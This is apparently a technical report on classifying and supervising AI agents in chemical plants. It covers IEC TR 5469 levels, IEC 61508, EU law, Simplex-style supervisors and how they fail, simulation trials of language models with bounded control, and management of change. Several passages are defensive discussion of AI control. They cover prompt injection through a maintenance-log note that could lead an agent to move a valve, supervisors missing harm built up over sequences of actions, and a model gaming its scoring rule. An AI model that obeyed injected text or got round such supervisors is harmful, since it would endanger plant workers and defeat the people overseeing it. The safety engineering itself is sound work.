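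The adviser's result follows from two judgements, though it looks harsh given that plants already use such assistants. The adviser is level C because its advice can change what an operator does about an alarm, and therefore how often the trip has to act. It is probably class III because a language model that accepts any question and can give any answer leaves engineers unable to define the range of cases to test. A developer might get it into class II by restricting the model to, for example, twenty approved messages. Engineers could then list the situations that call for each message and test those.

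The report writer stays at level D only while nobody uses its reports for safety decisions. If the maintenance team starts using the monthly report to identify overdue relief-valve tests, an omission could leave a valve untested, so the report writer moves to level C even though its software has not changed.

Designers can also change a system's level deliberately. TR 5469 suggests redesigning the system to separate the risks from the AI's influence, which effectively converts it to level C. At the reactor, the neural network could give an early warning while a conventional pressure trip provided the protection. Having a conventional system supervise the AI is one way to achieve this separation.

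### Where learned models fall short

A learned model has no written specification to start from. Developers instead express the intended behaviour through their choice of training data and loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. If the model is supposed to detect a loss of cooling, that requirement may exist only as a few hundred recordings of cooling failures. A reviewer can check that the recordings exist, but has no statement of the required behaviour to compare with the finished model.

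A learned model lacks traceability for the same reason. In a conventional trip function, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and then to the test that checks that code. After an unexpected trip, the engineer can follow the same path backwards. A learned model has no individual requirements to trace, and its route from input to decision often does not resemble human reasoning.

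Separability is the least obvious of these demands. Engineers normally give each hazard its own safeguard and keep the safeguards from interfering with each other, so that each can be verified separately. Conventional trip logic can check for high pressure separately from lost cooling, but in a neural network both checks depend on the same parameters. Adding training data on blocked outlets may make the network worse at detecting lost cooling, so the developer has to test everything again.

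Code coverage is also a weaker measure of testing for neural networks than for conventional software. Testers of conventional software examine the structure of both the problem and the program, and the two roughly match. For example, a rule about start-up conditions usually has its own branch in the code, so an untested branch points to an untested situation. But a single input usually runs every line of a simple neural network, so testers can reach full code coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network behaves. TR 5469 also describes how tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can produce vastly different outputs, so testers cannot assume that nearby inputs produce similar results.

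For class II systems, TR 5469 replaces some of the missing assurance with questions about the data, all of which start from the hazard analysis. For lost cooling, engineers would ask:

- Do the data include it at all?
- Do the test data cover the reasonable variations, such as a loss at start-up, at full load or with a half-empty reactor?
- Are there enough examples of each, and are they diverse enough?
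- Does the model give the same answer when the readings vary in ways that a person would consider unimportant?

Answering yes to all of these questions still does not prove that the model learned the intended behaviour. TR 5469 acknowledges that training may fail to produce it even from well-designed data.

The more ambitious approach is to explain what the model does in terms people can understand. If engineers could explain its behaviour completely, they could treat the model as class I. But even decision trees, which people traditionally regard as easy to read, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications, and a system's explanation of its decision can be clear but wrong or incomplete.

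### AI in the editions of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Fault correction here means responding to faults while the system is running. This is the only use of AI that the edition mentions, so it gives developers very little help with other uses. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor, so the frequent claim that IEC 61508 prohibits AI goes too far.

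The third edition adopts the TR 5469 classes as "software technology classes". In the draft IEC circulated for voting between February and May 2025, Part 1 applies to class I algorithms. It also applies to class II, in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification for AI. It excludes class III algorithms, but a note allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs them. A company could therefore claim SIL 2 for a processor without a basis for any claim about the model running on it.

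Part 3, on software, was less clear in the 2025 draft. Its scope clause applies the standard to class I, then continues with the words "software technology class II and III" without a verb. This could mean that Part 3 applies to all three classes, or that someone deleted "does not apply to" while editing. Since Part 1 sets the general requirements and clearly excludes class III, an editing error is more likely than a decision to include that class.

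IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The November vote is over, but IEC still lists Part 1 as in development and gives no result, so the 2010 edition remains the published one.

The published summary of the final draft describes the treatment of AI in the same words as the foreword of the 2025 draft. Beyond the hazard and risk analysis, the standard relies on references to outside guidance. This suggests that the committee kept its approach, though the summary does not reproduce the clause that admits particular classes. The summary of Part 3 lists no change concerning AI classes. IEC also mentions a separate annex on "data driven systems", a term that in the 2010 edition refers to software that engineers configure with tables of data, not to machine learning.

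Most of the practical requirements for class II will therefore come from TS 22440. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, which TR 5469 could not. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as covering AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are meant to apply it together with the relevant functional safety standard. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and covers machine learning in particular detail.

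TS 22440 is not finished. Serbia's standards institute lists Part 3, which contains examples of application, as a committee draft, an early version sent to national bodies for comment. The comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC 61508 appears in early 2027, as the 61508 Association expects, it may refer developers of class II systems to a specification that has not yet been published.

### A worked classification: hydrogen leaks on ships

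Few papers state where their designs belong in the grid. An exception is *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, which describes a system intended for ships taking on compressed hydrogen from the shore. Hydrogen can burn at concentrations from 4% in air. When the sensors detect that concentration, the emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. The system is meant to warn operators early enough to avoid a shutdown, which is costly and disruptive.

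After a sensor detects a leak, several small neural networks take ten seconds to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. The forecast appears on a map in the control room. The system may also recommend slower fuelling, more ventilation or water sprinklers, but an operator decides whether to do any of these.

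The designers assign the AI system to level D. They have good grounds to say it is outside the safety function, because the separate shutdown system meets its required integrity level without the AI. The AI works from copies of the shutdown sensors' readings and cannot operate any equipment.

But level D also requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function, and this system is meant to change how often the shutdown has to act. If the forecasts are good, operators slow the fuelling in time and the shutdown acts less often. If a forecast is too low, an operator who would have reacted to the rising sensor readings may wait until the shutdown has to act. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate, in either direction, as its example of level C.

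The errors are large enough for this to matter. Given the true leak rate, the forecast misses the measured concentration by 1.8 percentage points on average. In service nobody knows the leak rate, and with the networks' estimate the average error rises to 2.5 points. The flammability limit is 4%, so a forecast that was 2.5 points too low would show a safe 2% when the true concentration was a flammable 4.5%. The errors may well be smaller at low concentrations, which the average does not show. The display does warn operators about uncertainty, but the 95% range was nearly 13 points wide on average, even with the true leak rate supplied.

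Level C fits the hydrogen system better than level D. The system could be classed as level D if "impact on the safety function" meant only an effect on whether the shutdown works when needed, provided that copying the sensor readings cannot disturb the shutdown controller. But an AI that only changes the demand rate would then also be level D, which would contradict the example for level C. The paper presents its classification as an interpretation and its design as an initial baseline, so the classification can be revised.

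Reclassification would require little extra work from the designers. The models are probably class II, which must meet additional requirements at level C, and the design already includes some measures that are likely to be required. An input guard checks the sensor data, a monitor flags unfamiliar conditions, and the designers tested the forecasts on experiments kept out of the training data. The largest gap would be the lack of evidence about real ships. The data come from 32 experiments and simulations of a channel 5.8 metres long, with few examples of leaks faster than 1 gram per second. The designers would also have to rule out learning in service, which level D permits but their present design does not include.

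For a language-model adviser, the same move from D to C would have much greater consequences, because the grid's classification would change from "existing standards are enough" to "no known method". Suppliers therefore have a strong incentive to call an adviser level D. A buyer can test the label by asking whether anyone would act differently in a hazardous situation because of what the AI displayed. If so, segregating its software is not enough to justify level D.

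### Safety components in European law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction with the term "safety component", which it defines as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The first part of this definition corresponds roughly to levels A1 and A2. The second part extends into level C, since an agent that controls the reactor's pressure performs no safety function but could endanger people if it failed. A level D agent that writes reports would meet neither part.

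The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to only some AI safety components. They cover a component of a product that falls under certain EU laws, such as the one on pressure equipment, if an outside body has to assess that product. They also cover safety components used in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical production is not among these areas, so an agent at a chemical reactor would come under the rules mainly through product law.

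The Machinery Regulation of 2023 defines a safety component more narrowly. The component, which can be software, must serve a safety function, be placed on the market separately from the machine, and not be necessary for the machine to run. The regulation requires an outside assessment when such a component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this requirement covers a neural network that stops learning before delivery, but TR 5469 still puts such a network in class II or III.

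The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The timetable for the AI Act is less settled. Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore check the current consolidated text of the Act for its deadline.

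### The case for admitting class III

Systems are in class III because nobody knew a suitable method for them in 2024, not because anyone had found them to be dangerous. A class III system could still be safer than what a plant has now, and excluding it would then leave people exposed to a risk that it would have reduced. This is most likely where conventional engineering has little to offer. TR 5469 observes that people often turn to AI when the physics is too complex for a scientific model.

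A site can gain a lot and lose little by adding a camera system that looks for people in a robot's working area, as long as it keeps its fences and nobody becomes less careful. For example, its robots might seriously injure someone once in a hundred years without the system, and the system might prevent nine in ten such accidents in trials. If the trials are representative, installing it cuts the frequency to once in a thousand years. If the trials are worthless and the system never works, the frequency stays at once in a hundred years because the earlier protections are still in place.

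That calculation changes if the site takes down a fence because it now has the camera. Suppose the fence prevented nine accidents in ten, so that without it the accident would be expected once in ten years. If the camera system doesn't work, removing the fence has made the accident ten times more likely. The argument for admitting class III is therefore much stronger for systems that add to existing protection than for systems that replace some of it.

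The committees' caution is easiest to understand in the second situation. Because class III has no requirements to meet, a company could offer only test results, which have the weaknesses already described. TR 5469 also gives a reason to expect trouble in rare events, which are what a trip is for. Training on more and more common cases can steer a model away from less frequent but real behaviour. The model may also learn to satisfy its scoring rule in an unintended way. In one example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people learns to follow them around and misses critical events elsewhere.

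Developers of safety applications do not generally dispute this. The hydrogen paper was written by designers who want AI in safety-related systems, yet it concludes that data-driven models still cannot achieve the low failure rates such systems require.

The table is harder to defend at level C. By definition, the failure of a helpful level C system is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable, yet the table has no accepted route for a class III system there either. Read strictly, it gives a plant no way to justify a language model that points out a forgotten valve to an operator, even if all the existing protection stays in place. The committees can argue that operators may become less attentive when an adviser is usually right, and that a detector that stops the plant too often causes extra restarts, which are themselves hazardous. But a plant can look for both effects in its hazard analysis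 without proving anything about the inside of the model.

A system can also move out of class III without being changed. The definition refers to the methods available, so a new way of verifying neural networks could put the system in class II. Until then, a plant operator can use class III AI near a hazard at level D. An operator that uses it at level C should have enough conventional protection to meet the plant's risk target without the AI.

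## What an AI agent may read, recommend and operate in a plant

The grid in TR 5469 classifies an AI system by its effect on a safety function. An engineer installing one must also settle practical questions, such as whether the agent can send anything back into the plant and what can block its commands. The six placements below are ordered from least to most authority.

| Placement | Typical failure | What stops it | Evidence to expect |
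|---|---|---|---|
| Reads exported data | Someone acts on a wrong report | A person who compares the report with plant records | Spot checks against those records |
| Reads live data | The connection slows the plant network or lets an attacker in | One-way transfer of data | Load tests and a security assessment |
| Recommends | The operator follows bad advice, or waits for advice that never comes | The operator's other instruments, then the trip | Trials on past events, then months alongside operators |
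| Acts after approval | The operator approves a bad command, or the plant changes before it runs | The approval, range limits in the controller, then the trip | The same trials, plus tests that no command runs unapproved or late |
| Bounded control | The agent makes a series of bad moves faster than anyone notices | A conventional supervisor, then the trip | Verification of the supervisor and its fallback, and staged trials of the agent |
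| Changes safety logic | The trip doesn't work when needed | At best a mechanical device, such as a relief valve | Everything that a safety-related system needs |

An agent also brings with it the failures from the rows above its own. One that moves valves can still overload a network.

### Reading plant data

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and eight other agencies sort AI uses by their place in the plant's network, using the Purdue model. This common scheme numbers a plant's systems from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5.

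| Level | Systems | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to spot deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control systems and screens for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
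| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the database of past measurements | Predicting maintenance needs, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows, and joint analysis of plant and IT data |

According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The table's level 1 entry needs more caution, because a model that maintains a safe state performs a safety function and would probably need the evidence for usage level A1.

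An AI system's network level is also a poor guide to its authority. A language model on the business network that writes the maintenance schedule can leave a relief valve untested, while an anomaly detector on a local controller may only write to a log.

The agencies prefer plants to push data out to the AI. A server inside the plant network sends selected measurements to the AI system, which has no standing connection into that network. The server can send new readings every few seconds, so the data can stay current. An attacker who takes over the AI system cannot use that link to reach a controller. An agent that queries plant systems directly needs such a connection, and its queries can also slow the network down. One requirement in the guidance's fictional generator example is that data collection stay within 80% of the network's bandwidth.

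Read-only access also limits the damage from prompt injection, an attack in which the agent treats text it reads, such as a contractor's note in the maintenance log, as an instruction. The attack might cause a read-only agent to produce a false report, but it might cause an agent with write access to move a valve.

According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal obligations, so a plant that queries its controllers from the cloud does not break any rule by departing from it.

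### Recommending, and acting after approval

The guidance's strongest warning is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. CISA's reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

The guidance does not define a safety decision, and it is hard to separate one from an ordinary operating decision. Choosing a setpoint far below the trip limit looks like an ordinary operating decision, while keeping a reactor running with a suspect pressure transmitter is clearly a safety decision. An agent can largely make the second decision for a tired operator by recommending it. The argument that models are unreliable has weakened as they have improved, but their reliability in rare events is hard to prove, which supports the same rule.

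If the agent prepares commands and a person approves them, each approval must apply to one exact command and expire after a short time. Suppose the agent proposes at 14:00 to raise the feed to a reactor by 5%, and the operator approves it at 14:20. If cooling has deteriorated since the proposal, the operator has approved a command prepared for different plant conditions. The software should discard a proposal when it gets too old or the relevant measurements have changed.

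Some companies already work this way with changes to their plant networks. Timo Lindfors of Advania, an IT services company, told the Finnish trade publication ETN that people first want the AI to explain what it is about to do, why, and with what risks. They then make the change themselves or let the AI make it. Some critical sites require a second expert to check even a change made by a person. Lindfors wants equivalent control over AI, especially a plan for undoing the change that is ready before the change is made.

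An undo plan works well for a network, where a technician can restore the previous settings, but less well for a reactor. Closing a feed valve does not remove the material that has already entered the reactor, so the important check has to come before the action.

### Bounded control step by step

An operator can't sensibly approve a valve movement every minute, but CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Bounded control is meant to address this by using conventional software to block bad commands. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of autonomous vehicles, compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes.

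For example, take a reactor that trips at 10 bar:

1. The agent reads the measurements and proposes to raise the pressure setpoint from 8.5 to 9.5 bar.
2. A supervisor, which here means a conventional program and not a person, checks whether the proposal would keep the pressure inside a safe region.
3. The supervisor passes the proposal, limits it to 9 bar, or replaces it. If the pressure is already too close to the trip limit, the supervisor disconnects the agent and hands control to a simple fallback controller, which cuts the heating and opens a vent.
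4. The ordinary control loop moves the valves.
5. The trip measures the pressure with its own transmitter and shuts the reactor down at 10 bar, regardless of what the agent and the supervisor have done.

Handing control to a fallback is called the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes an alternative called shielding, which rejects or modifies individual actions but leaves the agent in charge.

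Either way, most of the burden of proof moves from the agent to the supervisor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought in which engineers thoroughly verify the monitor, the switching logic and the backup controller so that they can certify a system whose main controller they cannot verify. The main controller can then be a neural network or a human pilot.

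### When the supervisor has to switch

Switching to the fallback controller when the pressure reaches the limit is too late, because the reactor keeps heating for a while after the fallback cuts the heat. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the limits, from recoverable states. A recoverable state is an admissible state from which the fallback controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. The supervisor also needs a margin for what could happen before its next check.

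If the pressure can rise at a rate of at most r, the supervisor should switch as soon as

pressure ≥ trip limit − r × (time between checks + time the fallback needs)

If the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a minute, the supervisor checks it every minute, and the fallback needs three minutes to stop a rise, the supervisor has to switch to the fallback at 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2 bar. At 9.6 bar, everything on the operator's screen is still within limits, but in the worst case the fallback can no longer prevent a trip.

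Less frequent checks reduce production. If the supervisor checked only every five minutes, it would have to switch at 8.4 bar, and the agent would lose much of the range in which it might have been useful. A supervisor can recover some of this range by calculating which states the plant could reach from its present one, instead of always assuming the fastest possible rise. In the vehicle study, a program calculates every position the car could reach within a short time and switches to the safety controller if any of them touches an obstacle or another car's possible positions.

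The supervisor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it reconnects the agent as soon as the pressure falls to 9.1 bar, the agent may immediately raise the pressure again, and control will pass back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to stabilise the system before the agent regains control, and uses a minimum average time between switches to decide when the system is stable enough.

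### Where bounded control breaks

The calculation holds only if its inputs are correct. If a new feedstock lets the pressure rise by 0.3 bar a minute, a supervisor that switches at 9.2 bar can let it reach 9.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 10.4 bar. The supervisor has not malfunctioned, but its safe region was calculated for the way the reactor behaved before the feedstock changed.

The supervisor can also act too late. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run in every control cycle, and that an operating system fault can crash either of them. An agent and a supervisor that share a computer can therefore fail together. If the supervisor in the example freezes for two minutes, the pressure can again reach 10.4 bar.

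In both cases the trip acts at 10 bar and the reactor stops safely. It is more serious if the supervisor and the trip share a sensor. If the transmitter reads 1.2 bar too low, the supervisor switches at a reading of 9.2 bar, when the true pressure is already 10.4 bar. A trip with its own transmitter would have acted by then, but one that uses the same transmitter would not act until the true pressure reached 11.2 bar.

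One of the faults in the simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) is a pressure reading that is 1.2 bar too low. The plant's 11 protective interlocks use the true state of the simulation, so the fault affects the ordinary controllers but not the interlocks. A trip in a real plant has no access to the true state, so it depends on a separate, working transmitter.

The fallback may also fail. A supervisor can choose only among actions that the equipment can still carry out, and in the same simulation a fault can keep a vent mostly shut when an interlock commands it to open fully. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they evaluated would have kept the plant running.

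### Changing safety logic

All of this assumes that the agent cannot touch the trip, the one protection that the other failures leave standing.

In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, the interlocks can override the agent because they act after it. The ordinary controllers issue a command, which the agent may adjust within permitted ranges before it reaches the interlocks. For example, the agent may set the reactor pressure anywhere from 2.5 to 3.4 bar. The first pressure interlock acts at 4 bar, a threshold the agent cannot change.

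The agent's account should have no permission to write to the safety system, and preferably no network route to it. An instruction not to write to it is weaker protection, because the agent may misread the instruction or an attacker may override it. Engineers also have to look for indirect routes. An agent assigned only to setpoints can still change a trip if it has administrator rights on the workstation that engineers use to program the trip.

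An agent may still recommend a change to safety logic, which an engineer can take through the modification phase like any other proposal. If a language model made the change itself, the lack of accepted methods for class III would be a problem.

### Language models under supervision

Since July 2026, several simulation studies have given language models limited control. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) is the most favourable. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The model could not move valves directly, but it could change setpoints within limits, switch on control features that engineers had prepared, run approved procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown.

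Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each. With the basic controls alone, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, it never tripped. It also never tripped with the plant's conventional advanced control or with a fixed table of rules that had the same tools as the model. The model's advantage was in diagnosis. It identified the cause of the trouble in all 15 dangerous runs, compared with 2 for the rule table.

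By the earlier calculation for runs without failure, 39 successes could not support a failure probability below about 0.07, even if the runs were independent and representative of a real plant. Alhazmi does not claim a safety integrity level.

When Alhazmi removed the supervisor's checks altogether, Claude Sonnet-5 still succeeded in all 39 runs. In the main trial, the forward simulation that was supposed to veto dangerous actions never vetoed one. This is good news about the model, but the trial hardly tested the supervisor, which is of more interest for bounded control.

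Checks made more difference for a weaker model. Vyas and Mercangöz tested four language models on 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant when no agent intervened. With their proposals checked, three of the models reduced this to between 5 and 8 stops. The fourth, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without checks, 7 when fixed rules rejected inadmissible actions, and 15 when a language model judged its proposals instead. Each combination ran only once, so the difference between 13 and 15 may be chance, but the result gives no reason to use a language model to check proposals.

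A plant stop in these studies is usually an interlock working as intended. Fewer stops therefore mean fewer demands on the protection system, which is a safety benefit as well as a commercial one. However, Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the model generated its response, whereas a real reactor would have kept running. Alhazmi's plant ran for three minutes of simulated time before each accepted action took effect.

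Checking one action at a time can miss trouble that builds up over a sequence of acceptable actions, and better rules for single actions would not fix this. Across all the model configurations that Alhazmi tested, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip, and 2 of those trips followed such a sequence. In one of the two, GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and its corrections drained a vessel until an interlock acted. The models acted in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, but only this GLM-5.2 run led to a trip.

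In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A supervisor simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead and replaced any that would break one of nine limits with the last target it had accepted. In the largest campaign the supervisor intervened 590 times, and in 534 of these the column's normal specification lay exactly on a safety limit. The supervisor also corrected harmful proposals, but where the specification and the limit coincided, it made a well-behaved column impossible to run. Engineers need to leave room between the two before they install the supervisor.

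Rosenthal also compared the agent with a conventional predictive controller. The agent was better at moving the column to a new target away from its usual operating point, but it accumulated about ten times as much error when holding the column steady against disturbances. Rosenthal concludes that conventional control should remain the default and that an agent should step in only where re-planning is needed.

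### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, followed a similar principle at its Yokkaichi plant, where a column purifies butadiene, the raw material for the rubber. Operators had to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and conventional controllers had not been able to automate the task. The company gave it to a Yokogawa controller trained by reinforcement learning, the same general method used at Fadhili.

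Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the companies introduced the controller in stages. It first learned on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its behaviour. Then, for six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The controller moved the valves itself only after that, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. Operators could switch it off at any time.

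From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year the controller handled seasonal temperature swings of 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that it stays within 5% of the target level. According to ENEOS, the controller has now been in use for more than four years without problems from the model.

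These figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. If we accept them, they are strong evidence that a learned controller can do this job well, but weaker evidence about rare dangerous failures. Four years is about 35,000 hours, and by the rule of three, a run of that length without a dangerous failure supports a dangerous failure rate no higher than one in 11,700 hours. IEC 61511 allows companies to assume a much lower rate, one in 100,000 hours, for an ordinary control system.

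The record also covers more than one version of the system. Yokogawa installed a new version of the model in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant's staff have continued to refine it. But the safety case at Yokkaichi does not depend on the record, because the interlocks would still work if the controller failed.

During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had a stop button but apparently weren't sure they were allowed to use it. In an emergency, the time spent on that call could matter.

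*Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, a Honeywell article (Ford, 2026), describes a more ambitious trial in which an agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight at the Ruwais site of Borouge, a plastics producer in Abu Dhabi. The article omits how many situations the agent handled, how long it ran and what limits applied. Until Honeywell or Borouge publishes these details, the trial shows that a large producer was willing to try this on a live plant, but provides very little evidence of how safe it was.

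### How much autonomy operators allow

The available surveys mostly cover cybersecurity for operational technology, where an AI system monitors networks and devices for attacks. They therefore provide little information about using AI with valves and reactors, but they indicate how far companies trust AI with plant systems.

The largest is Honeywell's 2026 benchmark report. Mitchell (2026), in *Honeywell flags OT cybersecurity visibility gap in industry*, gives the sample as more than 600 cybersecurity risk, compliance and operations leaders in the Americas, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Their sectors include energy, oil and gas, healthcare and manufacturing. Trend, a news agency in Azerbaijan, reports these results:

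| Security task | Use AI for it | Report autonomous or agentic operation |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting threats | 72% | 23% |
| Continuous monitoring | 68% | 23% |
| Keeping an inventory of devices | 59% | 19% |

Honeywell sells industrial automation and security products, so it has an interest in showing that AI is normal. The respondents may also overrate themselves. Mitchell reports that 88% called their security programmes mature, but only 21% could track every system they had.

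A survey by Takepoint Research, sponsored by the security vendors Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, found much less autonomy. According to its press release, reposted by Webull, 5.0% of respondents have agentic AI for plant cybersecurity in production and 16.2% have it in pilots. Honeywell's figure of 23% may be higher because its wording, "autonomous or agentic", could include a conventional tool that blocks a suspicious connection by itself.

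Advania's survey of plant networks is less formal, and ETN's report on it gives no sample size. According to the report, AI helps monitor networks and plan changes, but people want to keep making the decisions themselves. Lindfors knows of no Finnish site where AI changes such a network without human approval. Advania sells network services, though the finding doesn't obviously help it sell AI.

For comparison, a non-commercial survey by Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, covered 54 organisations. In *Laajat tulokset* (2026), 90% of respondents used AI. Of those, 29% (about 14 organisations) used it for something critical to their core business, and 92% used it for something non-critical. Traficom calls the results indicative. A critical use does not necessarily involve equipment.

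None of these surveys counts the plants where AI moves valves. They agree that AI most often assists people, who then decide.

### How an adviser becomes safety-related

An advisory agent can become safety-related without any change to its software because operators change their habits, as happened with the report writer when the maintenance team began to use the reports.

Suppose a pump seal starts to leak slowly and no alarm reveals it. An operator who scans the trend displays misses one such leak in ten. The company adds an AI adviser that misses one in twenty. If the operator keeps scanning, and the two miss leaks for unrelated reasons, both miss only one leak in 200.

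After some months of good advice, the operator stops opening the trend displays on quiet nights and looks only when the adviser reports something. The plant then misses one leak in 20. This is still better than before the adviser was introduced, so nobody sees a reason to worry in the incident figures. But the operator now takes the adviser's silence to mean that all is well. If an update makes the adviser miss one leak in three, the plant will also miss one in three, whereas an operator who was still scanning the displays would have kept that to one in 30.

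CISA's guidance warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it. The guidance recommends training operators to check the AI's output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors or their own senses.

Training will not help much if the operator no longer has time to check. Hydrocarbon Engineering reports that Experion Cognition, the Honeywell product demonstrated at Ruwais, can increase the operator's scope of responsibilities. An operator with twice as much equipment to watch has half as long for each trend display, so a company that expands the operator's scope may also be creating reliance on the AI.

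A company can look for the change directly. It can check the control system's logs to see how often operators open the trend displays when the adviser has reported nothing. It can also run a drill with the adviser switched off to see whether they still find a simulated leak. Supervisors can ask whether anyone has cut an inspection round or removed a step from a procedure because the adviser covers it.

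If the operators can no longer manage without the adviser, the company has to treat it as part of the protection and produce the evidence required for that role. There is no accepted way to do this for a language model in class III, so in practice the company would have to bring back the inspection rounds and give the operators time to look at the trends again.

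## How a proposed change is reviewed, and what an AI agent may do in the review

An agent that runs a reactor within fixed limits may well find that the plant could make more product outside them. Moving a limit is a change, so it has to go through management of change (MOC). An agent can do much of the work in that procedure, but how much it can decide depends on the legal text and the consequences of a wrong decision.

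### What the US rule requires

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates management of change (MOC) in paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The standard covers processes that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a flammable gas in one location.

Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of such a process. The same applies to changes to facilities if they affect the process. A different catalyst, a bypass pipe and a rewritten start-up instruction all count as changes. The only exemption is replacement in kind, where the new item "satisfies the design specification".

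Under OSHA's guidance on the standard, operators may adjust operating conditions within the established limits, but running the plant outside them requires an MOC review. If a reactor's upper temperature limit is 150 °C, an agent that raises the temperature from 140 to 148 °C is operating the plant, but raising it to 152 °C is a change that requires review.

The procedures must make sure that people address five matters before any change:

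- the technical basis for it
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period, for example whether the change is permanent or a four-week trial
- the authorisation it needs.

OSHA lets employers decide who authorises which changes. Its rule doesn't specify a grade of manager or require a committee, and because it dates from 1992, it doesn't mention software that could approve a change. The text therefore doesn't explicitly forbid an AI agent to authorise one, but the employer would still be responsible for the result.

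Before start-up, the employer must inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects. The employer must update any operating procedures that the change alters, and likewise the process safety information, which is the written record of the plant's hazards, technology and equipment. A facility modification significant enough to alter that record also needs a pre-startup safety review. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place, that the management of change (MOC) requirements have been met and that training is complete.

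The standard lists no amendment after 2013. OSHA has a revision on its agenda, but J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* lists it as a long-term action. AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026) dates the latest agenda to 3 July 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75, which lists the same five matters in the text reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024). According to Sidley's *U.S. EPA Issues Latest Proposal to Amend the Risk Management Program* (2026), EPA proposed in February 2026 to scale back its 2024 amendments and align its programme more closely with OSHA's.

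### Impact analysis under IEC 61511

If a proposed change affects an automatic trip or another instrumented safety system, Clause 17 of the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) also requires the company to analyse the change's impact on functional safety. If the change would affect safety, the work goes back to the first lifecycle phase involved, such as the specification if a trip setting is changing, or the hazard analysis if a new hazard has been discovered.

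Nobody may start the modification without authorisation, and qualified, trained personnel must carry it out. The company must record the reason for the change, the hazards, the impact analysis, the approvals and the configuration history. It must also record tests showing that the change works and tests showing that it has not damaged the parts nobody meant to change.

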